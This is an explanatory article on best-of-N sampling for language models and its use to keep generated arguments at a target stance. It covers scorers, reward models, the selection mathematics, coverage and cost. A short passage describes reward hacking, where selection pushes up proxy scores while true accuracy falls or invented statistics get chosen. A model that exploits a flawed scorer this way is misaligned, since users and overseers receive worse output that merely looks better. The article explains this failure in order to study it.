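# Best-of-N sampling for language models and its use to keep responses on a target position

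## What best-of-N sampling is and what it means to drift from a position

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better text from a language model without changing the model. A program sends the model the same prompt N times, scores every response, and returns the one with the highest score. Developers mostly use it to raise general quality, for instance to get a more accurate answer or a clearer summary. It may also help when a response has to express a position fixed in advance, such as mild support for a higher fuel tax. Responses often overstate the position, hedge so much that it is lost, or argue for the other side. If a few of the N responses do express it correctly, a program that can recognise them can return one.

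### Why one prompt gives many responses

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a separate procedure called decoding uses those probabilities to choose one. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the two basic options. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same text each time. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. Two samples that differ by one early word can then continue quite differently.

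A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The model first produces a raw number $z_i$ for each token $i$, and the sampler divides these numbers by the temperature $T$ before converting them to probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with raw numbers 2 and 1. The first token has a probability of 73% at $T = 1$, 88% at $T = 0.5$ and 62% at $T = 2$. Higher temperatures make responses more varied but also more likely to be nonsense.

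Best-of-N needs varied responses. Close to temperature zero, all N responses are nearly identical, so choosing among them makes little difference. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), which introduced Google's chatbot Meena, lists ten sampled replies to the question "Why do you like the ocean?" In one, the speaker loves snorkelling and has moved to Hawaii to study marine biology. In another, the speaker has been to Hawaii, found it too hot and is "not one for the beach". The attitude changed from sample to sample along with the wording. This is a problem for anyone who needs one particular attitude, but it also means that selection can favour the responses that express it.

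### The algorithm, and one run by hand

The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw N responses to the prompt from an unchanged language model, the base model. These are the candidates.
2. Give each candidate a score. Whatever assigns the score is the scorer.
3. Return the candidate with the highest score.

For a prompt $x$, the program draws $y_1, \ldots, y_N$ independently from the base model $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ and returns the $y_i$ with the largest $s(x, y_i)$, where $s$ is the scorer. With $N = 1$, this is the same as sampling from the base model. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, stress that the method requires little access to the model. The user must be able to sample from it but doesn't need its weights or probabilities, so best-of-N works on a commercial model that returns only text.

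Take the proposition "We should increase fuel tax", and suppose the response must agree with it, though not strongly. The scorer is a second language model with an instruction to rate, from 0 to 10, how closely an argument matches that position. With N = 4, a run might look like this (the arguments and scores are invented):

| Candidate | Argument | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fuel tax must rise steeply and at once, and there is no respectable case for waiting. | 4 |
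| 2 | A higher fuel tax would cut emissions but hurt rural drivers, and it is hard to say which matters more. | 3 |
| 3 | A higher fuel tax would be hard on some drivers, but on balance it is a fair way to pay for roads. | 9 |
| 4 | Raising fuel tax punishes people who have no other way to get to work. | 0 |

The program returns candidate 3 unedited and discards the rest. If all four candidates had attacked the tax, it would have returned the highest-scoring one, so the method depends heavily on coverage, the probability that at least one of the N candidates is acceptable.

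### Scorers, and the gap between score and quality

The scorer can be anything that turns a prompt and a response into a number. Meena's designers used the model's own probability for each reply. For arithmetic or code, the scorer can simply check whether the answer is correct or the tests pass. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts such tasks with open-ended writing, which has no objective check that is easy to run. An argument about fuel tax is open-ended writing, so its scorer will normally be another model. This could be a classifier that outputs the probability of a label such as "supports the tax", or a general-purpose language model prompted to act as judge, as in the run above.

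A reward model is the other common choice. It is a model trained, usually on human comparisons, to predict how good a response is. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed people two summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. They then took a language model already trained to summarise, added a final layer that outputs a single number $r$, and trained it to minimise

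$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{other}})\big)$$

averaged over the comparisons, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. This loss shrinks as the preferred summary's number rises above the other's. After training, the difference between two scores is a prediction: a gap of one point means that a person would choose the higher-scoring summary about 73% of the time. Only the gap carries meaning, so a score of 2 on one prompt and a score of 2 on another needn't indicate equally good responses.

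Best-of-N sampling selects the response with the highest proxy score, which stands in for true quality. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that developers use a proxy because measuring how helpful or accurate a response is takes careful human checking, which is impractical for every candidate. The proxy is easier to obtain but somewhat inaccurate. Stiennon and colleagues found one such inaccuracy by having people make small edits that improved summaries. When the edits also shortened the summary, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger of two reward models scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Best-of-N with that reward model would favour long summaries a little more than readers do.

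A small bias like this matters more as N grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a candidate that scores well for the wrong reason. Schweisthal and colleagues found that, on school mathematics problems, the average score of the selected response kept rising with N while accuracy peaked and then fell. This is over-optimisation, more commonly called reward hacking, the term used by Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*.

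### Three methods that are easy to confuse with it

Majority voting, or self-consistency, also draws many responses to one prompt, but it has no scorer. It returns the most common answer, which *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (2025) recommends where reward models are noisy or expensive. The votes can also come from different models, as in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026). But voting requires answers that a program can extract and match, and *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025) notes that this is hard with free-form text. No two arguments about a fuel tax, for example, will be the same string. A program could instead label each argument's stance and vote on the labels. The more serious problem is that a vote returns whatever the model does most often, even if that is to drift from the target position.

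*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compared voting with a trained scorer for selecting an answer from 32 samples on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. When a minority of the samples were correct, voting picked a correct answer 38.8% of the time and the scorer 92.9%. When a majority were correct, both methods were right more than 99% of the time. On school mathematics, voting did better than the scorer when most samples were correct, by 99.7% to 92.7%, so a scorer is not always an improvement. But a base model that usually misses the required position produces mostly wrong samples, and voting then tends to select a wrong one.

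Another related method accepts the first response that scores above a threshold. The number of draws then varies from prompt to prompt, and the result is good enough rather than the best of a fixed pool. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, matched the reward of ordinary best-of-N with 15–35% fewer generations by deciding after each draw whether to stop. Because typical reward scores differ so much between prompts, their method learns a threshold for each prompt as it samples instead of using one fixed threshold for all of them.

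Training on the winners starts like best-of-N but also changes the model's weights. As *BrowserAgent* (2025) describes it, the developer generates several candidates per prompt, keeps the top performers and fine-tunes the model on them. Afterwards, a single draw is supposed to be better than before. Best-of-N leaves the weights unchanged and needs N draws every time. The terms are easy to confuse because "rejection sampling" is an old name for best-of-N, while "rejection sampling fine-tuning" means training on the winners.

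### Where the method came from

Generating many versions and ranking them is older than large language models. In *SPoT* (2001), Walker, Rambow and Rogati built a sentence planner for a telephone travel agent that had to confirm a caller's cities and date and ask for a departure time. One component generated up to 20 plans per turn by combining clauses more or less at random. Another ranked the plans using rules learned from two expert judges' ratings of 1,868 examples. The judges gave a 5 to a single fluent question and a 2 to a version beginning "Leaving in September. Leaving on the 1st." The plans the ranker chose were on average only 5% worse than the ones people rated highest. With a good ranker, the generator could be crude, so nobody had to write rules that made it produce good sentences every time.

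Meena applied the idea to a large neural model in January 2020, under the name sample-and-rank, with N = 20 and a temperature of 0.88. Later that year, OpenAI's summarisation work added a reward model based on human judgements of whole responses. Stiennon and colleagues mainly used theirs for reinforcement learning, training the summariser to earn higher scores. In a side experiment, they used best-of-N to compare scorers. They selected summaries with the reward models and with ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference summary, and asked people to judge the results. Quality peaked at a smaller N with ROUGE than with the reward models, and at a much lower level.

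Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) made best-of-N the main method in *WebGPT*. They trained GPT-3 to search the web and write long answers with references, then drew 4, 16 or 64 answers, depending on the size of the model, and kept the one the reward model ranked highest. People preferred the best of 64 to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. With reinforcement learning against the same reward model, the figure was 58%. Nakano and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that 64 attempts visit many more websites and the reward model scores the answers after the results of those visits are known. That advantage wouldn't apply to an argument written from memory.

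### Target positions and stance drift

All of these scorers were meant to measure how good a response was. Holding a position is a separate requirement, since a fluent, accurate and persuasive response can still argue for a different position.

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026). A proposition is a declarative statement, and a stance is an attitude towards it on a five-point scale: agree strongly, agree, neutral, disagree, disagree strongly. The target position is the stance a response must express, including its strength, so an argument on the correct side can still miss the target by being too strong or too weak.

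In Liu and colleagues' experiment, one call to a model wrote an argument of at most 100 words from an assigned stance, and a second call read the argument and picked a stance from the scale. They count any change between the two stances as stance drift, and none of the nine models they tested preserved more than 70% of stances on default settings. This definition combines errors in writing with errors in reading. In one case, GPT-5.4 was assigned "Disagree" and wrote an argument that nine human annotators labelled "Disagree" by majority vote, but it then read the argument as "Disagree strongly", so the error was in the reading. In best-of-N sampling, the base model does the writing and the scorer effectively does the reading, and their errors need different fixes. It is therefore more useful to limit "stance drift" to errors in writing, meaning any unintended difference between the target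 position and the position a response expresses.

Drift takes three main forms. The first candidate in the fuel-tax run overstates its position. The target was "agree", but "there is no respectable case for waiting" is what someone who agrees strongly would write. Liu and colleagues call this polarisation, and it was the dominant pattern when they ran GPT-5.4 on that proposition. Loss of neutrality occurs when the target is neutral but the response leans to one side, as in "Fuel tax has costs and benefits, though the benefits clearly win". In a reversal, the response takes the opposite side. Assigned "Agree" on the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned", GPT-5.4 produced an argument that opens "AI should not be abandoned, but its use should be approached carefully". Less often, responses came out weaker than the target.

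Several kinds of users need models to hold a position. In debate experiments, two models argue opposite sides in front of a judge, and if one quietly concedes, the judge never hears the case for its side. Nakano and colleagues suggest debate as a remedy for models that cherry-pick their references, but this only works if each model keeps arguing its side. Social scientists who use models as simulated survey respondents also need the strength of each position to hold. If every simulated respondent who agrees writes like someone who agrees strongly, the simulated public will look more divided than the real one. Liu and colleagues advise caution about using such substitutes where stated positions must be preserved.

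Drafting on someone's behalf is probably the most common case. Liu and colleagues cite usage data in which writing tasks made up more than 40% of ChatGPT's work-related use in the year to June 2025. A manager who mildly opposes a plan and asks for an email saying so wants the email to express mild opposition, not to denounce the plan.

Assistants also have to keep to a position when the user pushes against it, for example when a customer insists that a refund policy says something it doesn't. Even a loaded question can sway a model. Nakano and colleagues noticed that WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions built into a question and seemed to be influenced by the question's stance, although its users were only asking questions and didn't argue with it.

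## How selection changes what the model says

Best-of-N sampling changes the distribution of responses a reader sees without changing the base model. High-scoring responses appear more often than the model generates them, and low-scoring ones less often. The size of this change can be calculated from N with fairly short arithmetic, most of which applies whatever the scorer measures.

### The rank of the winner

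For any score $v$, let $F(v)$ be the share of the base model's responses to a prompt that score at or below $v$. $F$ converts each score to a rank between 0 and 1, so a response with rank 0.9 scores at least as well as 90% of the base model's responses. Assume for now that no two responses have the same score.

The winner scores at or below $v$ only if all N candidates do. Each candidate does so with probability $F(v)$, and the draws are independent, so

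$$P(\text{winner scores at or below } v) = F(v)^N$$

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) bases its analysis on this selection step. At N = 4, the selected response comes from the bottom half of the model's responses by score 6% of the time ($0.5^4$) and from the top tenth 34% of the time ($1 - 0.9^4$). At N = 16, it comes from the top tenth 81% of the time.

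The winner's average rank is $N/(N+1)$, or 0.8 at N = 4. This is also the probability that the selected response outscores a single fresh draw from the same model. Each of the N candidates and the fresh draw is equally likely to score highest, so the fresh draw beats all the candidates with probability $1/(N+1)$. The rest of the time, the best candidate beats it.

The formula gives the win rate under the scorer's ranking, but readers may rank the responses differently. At N = 64 it gives 98%, while people preferred WebGPT's best of 64 to a single answer only 68% of the time. Some of that gap comes from noise in human preferences, and some from the difference between the proxy score and true quality.

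Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every score or taking its logarithm leaves the same candidate on top. This suits reward models because pairwise comparisons of responses reveal an ordering but not a scale, as Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) point out in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*. But a rank doesn't show how good a response is. If none of the model's arguments about fuel tax expresses mild support, the one ranked 0.94 doesn't either.

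### How far the distribution moves

Gui and colleagues write the distribution of the winner as the base model's distribution multiplied by a factor that depends on rank:

$$\pi_N(y \mid x) = N\,F(y)^{N-1}\,\pi(y \mid x)$$

$F(y)$ is the rank of response $y$. At N = 4, the factor is 4 for a response at the top, 0.5 for one in the middle and 1/16 for one at the 25th percentile. Only responses ranked above 0.63 become more likely. At N = 16, the cut-off is 0.83.

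KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) condenses these changes into one number. For each selected response, take the logarithm of its probability after selection divided by its probability before, and then average over selected responses:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_N}\left[\log \frac{\pi_N(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and zero means that the two distributions are identical. For best-of-N the ratio inside the logarithm is just $N F^{N-1}$, so its logarithm is $\log N + (N-1)\log F$. The average of $\log F$ over winners is $\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log u \, du = -1/N$, which gives

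$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Nats are hard to interpret, so OpenAI offers a comparison with a simple rule. If a rule samples responses until one falls in a given subset, then returns that response, its KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the subset's probability. The last column of the table uses this to convert each value into a simple cut-off.

| N | Winner's average rank | KL divergence (nats) | Same KL as keeping only the top |
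|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 53% |
| 16 | 0.94 | 1.84 | 16% |
| 64 | 0.98 | 3.17 | 4% |
| 256 | 0.996 | 4.55 | 1% |

Quadrupling N adds at most 1.39 nats to the KL divergence from the original model, so moving much further from that model takes many more draws. In OpenAI's work on tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-N would need about 60,000 draws per prompt to move that far.

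Developers track this distance because a small one suggests that selection has left the model's other abilities largely intact. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard inequality behind that idea. If true quality lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$, selection can't raise its average by more than $R_{\max}\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. On a scale from 0 to 1, this limit is 0.56 at N = 4. At N = 64 it is more than 1, so it no longer constrains the average.

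The factor $N F^{N-1}$ gives a more useful limit because it never exceeds N. Suppose 1% of the base model's arguments contain an invented statistic, and the scorer ranks those arguments above all others. At most 4% of the selected arguments will contain one at N = 4, but up to 47% could at N = 64.

### When responses repeat or tie

The KL formula is exact when every individual response has a negligible probability. OpenAI stated this condition, but many later papers treated the formula as always exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that in general it is only an upper bound.

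They illustrate this with a model that has two possible outputs, each with probability 1/2, and a scorer that prefers the second. Best-of-N returns the second output with probability $1 - 1/2^N$. Even if it always returned the second output, the KL divergence from the original model would be only $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at N = 16 and keeps growing with N. It overestimates the divergence because further draws change nothing once the pool contains the best output.

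This matters more when the same response often comes up twice. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is too high by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$ nats. For a 100-word argument sampled at an ordinary temperature, any exact wording is so improbable that the error is negligible. The error is large for prompts like "What is the capital of France?", and with Gemma 9B, a small open model, they found the formula loose on such prompts even at N of about 20.

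Arguments about fuel tax may well tie on score even though they won't repeat word for word, because a judge that rates them from 0 to 10 has only 11 possible scores. If the program breaks ties at random, candidates with equal scores are interchangeable, and selection acts on the 11 scores much as it would on a model with 11 possible outputs. Suppose a tenth of the base model's arguments earn a 10. The KL divergence then can't exceed $\log 10$, or 2.30 nats, however large N is, whereas the formula gives 3.17 at N = 64. The win rate levels off at 95%, counting a tie as half a win, because one fresh draw in ten also scores 10.

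A coarse scorer therefore limits how strongly best-of-N can select. This does no harm if a 10 reliably means that an argument expresses the target position, because with a finer scorer the extra draws would only help choose between acceptable arguments. If the judge also gives a 10 to overstated arguments, more draws won't separate them from the good ones.

Beirami and colleagues also propose estimating the KL divergence more accurately by using the base model's probability for the selected response. A user whose commercial model returns only text can't compute this estimate and has to use the upper bound.

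### Coverage

For someone who needs a particular position, the average rank of the winner matters less than whether the pool contains an acceptable response at all. Let $p$ be the probability that a single draw is acceptable. All N independent draws miss with probability $(1-p)^N$, so

$$\text{coverage} = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

This is the earlier derivation in another form. If the scorer ranks every acceptable response above every unacceptable one, the unacceptable ones occupy the ranks from 0 to $1-p$, and the selected response is unacceptable with probability $(1-p)^N$. A scorer that makes mistakes will sometimes pass over an acceptable candidate, so coverage is the highest success rate selection can reach.

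If $p = 0.147$, a rate that comes up again in the section on measuring drift, a single draw fails about six times in seven. Coverage is 0.47 at N = 4, 0.72 at N = 8 and 0.92 at N = 16. With 16 draws and a good scorer, a model that rarely expresses the required position could therefore still do so for more than nine prompts in ten.

That calculation assumes that $p$ is the same for every prompt, which is unlikely. A model may often produce mild support for a fuel tax but almost never produce mild support for abandoning AI. In every row of the table, $p$ averages 0.147 over all prompts.

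| How $p$ varies between prompts | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.147 for every prompt | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| 0.05 for half, 0.244 for half | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| 0 for half, 0.294 for half | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

In the last row, 16 draws almost always succeed on the easier prompts and never on the others, so coverage stays at one half. For the same average $p$, variation between prompts always lowers coverage. The first few draws add the most coverage, so the easy prompts gain less from a higher $p$ than the hard prompts lose from a lower one. An estimate based on a single average will therefore be too high, and the error can be large even when N looks big enough to be safe.

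The remedy is to estimate $p$ separately for each prompt, though this takes many draws. Sixteen failures in a row happen 8% of the time when $p$ is 0.147 and 44% of the time when it is 0.05, so they don't show that sampling from a prompt can never succeed.

The formula also assumes independent draws. If a program asks the model for four different arguments in one response, they aren't independent, because the model conditions each one on those before it. That may help or hurt, but $1-(1-p)^N$ no longer applies.

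### Selection adds nothing to the pool

Best-of-N can only choose among responses the base model can already produce. A response with probability zero keeps probability zero, and a very rare one remains rare at any practical N. If one argument in 10,000 expresses the target position, 256 draws will include one only 2.5% of the time. Beirami and colleagues show the same effect with an artificial model whose best output has a probability of 1 in 10,000. As N rises, the distribution shifts a little and then stays nearly the same until N nears 10,000, when the best output starts to appear.

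Theoretical work on best-of-N usually assumes that the base model puts enough probability on high-scoring responses. Aminian and colleagues, for instance, require this because the model could otherwise exclude the best responses entirely. The assumption may not hold for stance drift. If the model reverses a position nearly every time, a better scorer won't help and a larger N will help only slowly. The user has to raise $p$, the probability that a single response keeps the position, by rewriting the prompt, changing the temperature or using another model before selecting again.

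Selection also does not combine candidates. If one argument has the right strength but contains a factual error, and another is accurate but overstated, best-of-N must return one of them, including its flaw.

### How close best-of-N comes to the best possible trade

Best-of-N is one of many ways to shift probability towards high-scoring responses, and it would be useful to know how much a cleverer way could gain. The usual benchmark is the distribution with the highest average score among all those within a given KL divergence of the base model. It has a known form:

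$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda s(x,y)}}{Z}$$

$\lambda$ sets how strongly the score counts, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the same target distribution. It trains a model to earn a higher reward while penalising its KL divergence from the starting model.

Sampling from this optimum directly is impractical. To pick even the next token, a program would have to sum over every possible continuation of the text, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*). Best-of-N avoids this sum because it needs only sampled responses and their scores.

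Best-of-N's win rate against the base model is close to the highest possible at the same KL divergence from that model. Gui and colleagues compared best-of-N with this optimum using rank as the score, which makes the average score equal to the win rate. The gap is largest at N = 2, at just under one percentage point, and shrinks as N grows. At the KL divergence of best-of-4, their formulas give a win rate of 80.4% for the optimum and 80.0% for best-of-4. At the same divergence, Beirami and colleagues' formulas give 73.5% for accepting the first response above a threshold. That method does worse because it treats a response that barely passes the same as an outstanding one. The comparison with the optimum assumes that no two responses get the same score but doesn't depend on how the model produces text, so it should also hold for long arguments if the scorer is fine-grained.

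Best-of-N comes close to the optimum because the factor $N F^{N-1}$ equals $N e^{(N-1)\log F}$, which has the same form as the optimum, with $\log F$ in place of the score and $N-1$ in place of $\lambda$. Best-of-N is therefore exactly optimal for someone who values a response by the logarithm of its rank. Gui and colleagues call it essentially equivalent to RLHF with a transformed reward. On a logarithmic scale, moving from rank 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as moving from 0.5 to 1, so best-of-N is better suited to avoiding bad responses than to separating good ones from the very best.

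*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that, with the scorer's original numbers instead of ranks, the two distributions match exactly only if the share of responses scoring at or below a value rises exponentially up to a maximum score. This result is for continuous scores. The paper also tests the matching reward on a toy model with $d$ equally likely outputs, where the gap is about $0.16/d^2$ nats at N = 10, which is tiny for any realistic vocabulary.

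Other results show that the best-of-N distribution and the optimum converge as responses get longer. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) proved the first of these in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* under two strong assumptions: the model picks each token without regard to the ones before it, and the reward is a sum of per-token rewards. In their setup, N grows with the response length $m$ as $N = e^{m\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the allowed KL divergence per token. The KL divergence between best-of-N and the optimum, divided by $m$, then goes to zero.

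Their proof relies on a lemma that holds without those assumptions. If a method stays within the KL limit and its average score is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, then its distribution is within $\lambda\epsilon$ nats of the optimum. So a method that scores nearly as well as the optimum produces nearly the same distribution of responses. With ranks as scores, best-of-4 is within about 0.02 nats of the optimum.

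Real language models take earlier tokens into account, and Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the convergence result to cover this. They model the text as a Markov process, in which each step depends on the current state, and the state can include a fixed number of previous tokens. The reward is a sum over adjacent pairs of states. With the same $N = e^{m\delta}$, the KL divergence per token between best-of-N and the optimum again goes to zero.

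This removes the least realistic assumption, but it still doesn't describe a stance scorer. A penalty for repeated phrases is a sum of local rewards, whereas a score for an argument's position isn't, because a final "but on balance I would still vote for it" can change how everything before it reads. The required N is also impractically large. For a response of 130 tokens and a modest 0.1 nats per token, $e^{m\delta}$ is about 440,000. Even if the gap per token vanishes, the gap over a whole response could still be sizeable.

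Numerical checks are more reassuring at ordinary values of N. Yang and colleagues generated random models and rewards with more than 1,000 possible outputs, and the KL divergence between best-of-N and the optimum did not exceed 0.01 nats for any N up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an explicit bound with a factor that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, though the bound also depends on the range of the reward and on $\lambda$. Results of this kind generally need bounded rewards, as *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) notes. A judge's rating from 0 to 10 is bounded, but a reward model's raw output has no built-in limit.

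Two variants approach the optimum more directly. Khalaf and colleagues' Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of candidates and comes within 0.007 nats of the optimum when the scores are ranks. Soft best-of-N picks the winner at random, favoring high scores. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025) show in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* that it converges to the optimum as N grows, if the reward is bounded and accurate.

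"Optimal" here means optimal for whatever the scorer rewards. KL divergence is an imperfect measure of what a reader would notice. Gui and colleagues trained small models on dialogue and summarisation, judging quality with an existing reward model. They compared a model trained to imitate best-of-8 with models trained by two common methods that learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. At similar win rates, the two methods nearly doubled the average length of a response, while imitating best-of-8 changed it little. The estimated KL divergence didn't capture these differences in length.

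## What more samples cost and what quality they buy

Each extra candidate takes about as much compute as the one before it but improves the expected quality of the chosen response by less. Whether it is worth generating depends largely on how accurately the scorer identifies good responses.

### The bill for one prompt

Users pay for the model to read the prompt and write N candidates, and for the scorer to read and rate each one. Providers charge by the token, and more for output than for input. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026, lists GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model that could act as scorer, costs $0.10 and $0.50.

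Suppose the prompt has 400 tokens and each argument has 130, or about 100 words. The scorer reads 400 tokens of instructions plus the argument, and writes 10 tokens. For 1,000 prompts, the bill is:

| | N = 1 | N = 8 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompt once | $0.80 | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| Writing the candidates | $1.30 | $10.40 | $83.20 |
| Scoring them | none | $0.46 | $3.71 |
| Total | $2.10 | $11.66 | $87.71 |

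These totals assume that the model processes the prompt once for all N candidates. Some interfaces allow this through a setting called `n`. According to an answer in the OpenAI developer forum thread *How does `n` parameter work in chat completions?*, the user then pays once for the prompt and for the output of every response. With 64 separate requests, the prompt would cost $51.20 instead of $0.80.

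Sharing the prompt across samples matters more when the prompt is long. If an assistant reads a 10,000-token policy document, one reading costs 2 cents, as much as writing 15 arguments, and 64 readings cost $1.28. OpenAI charges a twentieth of the normal input price for text it has recently stored in a cache. Caching reduces the cost of the 64 readings to roughly 10 cents, including the storage fee.

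The cost also depends on the scorer. If GPT-6.2 Sol rated its own arguments, scoring at N = 64 would cost $74 instead of $3.71. Reasoning adds even more because providers usually bill it as output. If the model wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each argument, the 64 candidates would cost $723 instead of $83. Users who can wait up to eight hours pay 40% less.

### Delay and energy

When the provider generates all N candidates in parallel, the user waits for the slowest one and then for the scoring. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, give three reasons why larger batches take longer. The longest of N responses tends to be longer when N is larger, some candidates queue if the server is full, and each decoding step slows down as the server handles more responses at once.

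Kashaniyan and Jannesari (2026), in *Sample Count Is Not Enough*, measured delay and energy use for two small open models solving school mathematics problems on a single graphics processor. Generating a batch of eight responses instead of one multiplied the average delay by 1.5 for one model and 1.8 for the other, and the energy per prompt by 1.6 and 2.0. Generating the eight one after another used nearly five times as much energy as the batch. A batch uses less energy because the processor loads the model's weights once per step for all eight responses.

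Eight candidates may therefore cost someone who runs their own model about twice as much as one, but a customer of a commercial model pays for eight times the output. In the same study, majority voting over eight candidates raised accuracy from 81.4% to 89.8% for the stronger model and from 51.4% to 69.8% for the weaker one.

### Why the returns fall

Suppose the scores of a model's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected score of the winner is then $\mu + \sigma a_N$, where $a_N$ is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, give the exact value:

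$$a_N = N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ is the share of the distribution below $z$. The integral has no simple general solution, but a rough argument gives its growth with N. The best of N draws lies near the level that one draw in N exceeds on average. The share of a normal distribution above a level $u$ shrinks roughly as $e^{-u^2/2}$, and setting this equal to $1/N$ gives $u \approx \sqrt{2\ln N}$.

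| N | Exact $a_N$ | $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ | Gain per extra draw since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 0.34 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.35 | 0.06 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.88 | 0.01 |

The approximation has the right shape but is more than half a standard deviation too high at these values of N. In the worked example, going from 1 candidate to 8 costs $9.56 per thousand prompts and raises the expected score by 1.42 standard deviations. Going from 8 to 64 costs another $76 and raises the score by only 0.92 more.

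Wang and colleagues tested this on 12 long tasks, such as writing fast code for graphics processors or completing formal proofs. On each task, they ran about 100 independent copies of an agent based on Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model, for up to 12 hours each. An exact check scored every attempt. The best of 20 agents achieved 60–94% of the gain from about 100, and the best of 50 achieved 81–100%. The normal formula predicts 74% and 90%, near the middle of both ranges.

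The formula was less accurate at predicting the top score. On 9 of the 12 tasks, it predicted a best-of-100 score higher than any agent had reached, partly because real scores can cluster near an upper limit. A judge's ratings from 0 to 10 can do the same.

The gain also depends on $\sigma$. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored high on these tasks but varied little from run to run, so extra runs added little. Best-of-N sampling also helps little when a model overstates a position in nearly the same way every time.

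### Exact checks and imperfect scorers

If a program can check answers exactly, best-of-N returns a correct answer whenever the pool contains one, so the share of problems it solves equals its coverage, the share with at least one correct sample. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reports that on several such tasks, coverage rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of N. Each doubling of N then solves about the same number of additional problems but requires twice as many additional samples as the previous doubling. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that once the easy problems are solved, each further one often needs exponentially more computation.

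An imperfect scorer may pass over a good response in the pool. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, measured the resulting loss in quality. They sampled up to 128 responses per question from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, and used each of two reward models to select one. They also calculated how well perfect selection would do, and compared the results of both kinds of selection with GPT-4-Turbo, then a much stronger model.

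| Benchmark and largest N | Llama-3-8B, average sample | Best-of-N, two reward models | Best-of-N, perfect selection | GPT-4-Turbo, average sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, 128 | 64.4 | 84.2 and 85.7 | 98.3 | 83.8 |
| Code, 128 | 31.8 | 62.2 and 60.4 | 92.1 | 84.1 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge, 32 | 50.7 | 63.1 and 63.9 | 90.3 | 82.4 |
| Open-ended requests, 16 | 29.2 | 30.0 and 31.2 | 41.2 | 50.1 |

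Song and colleagues conclude that small models with best-of-N can match or surpass larger ones. With a real reward model, the small model won only in school mathematics, and narrowly. The other wins needed perfect selection, which inflates scores on multiple-choice questions because 32 attempts will often include a lucky guess. Both models are now old, so the comparison is little help in choosing a current one. The gap between real and perfect selection is more useful, and it was large on all four benchmarks.

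The open-ended requests are the closest of the four to writing an argument. On these requests, using a reward model to choose among sixteen samples raised the score by at most two points over a single sample, while perfect selection would have raised it by twelve. The reward models were general-purpose, and a scorer that only has to recognise a stated position may do better because its task is narrower.

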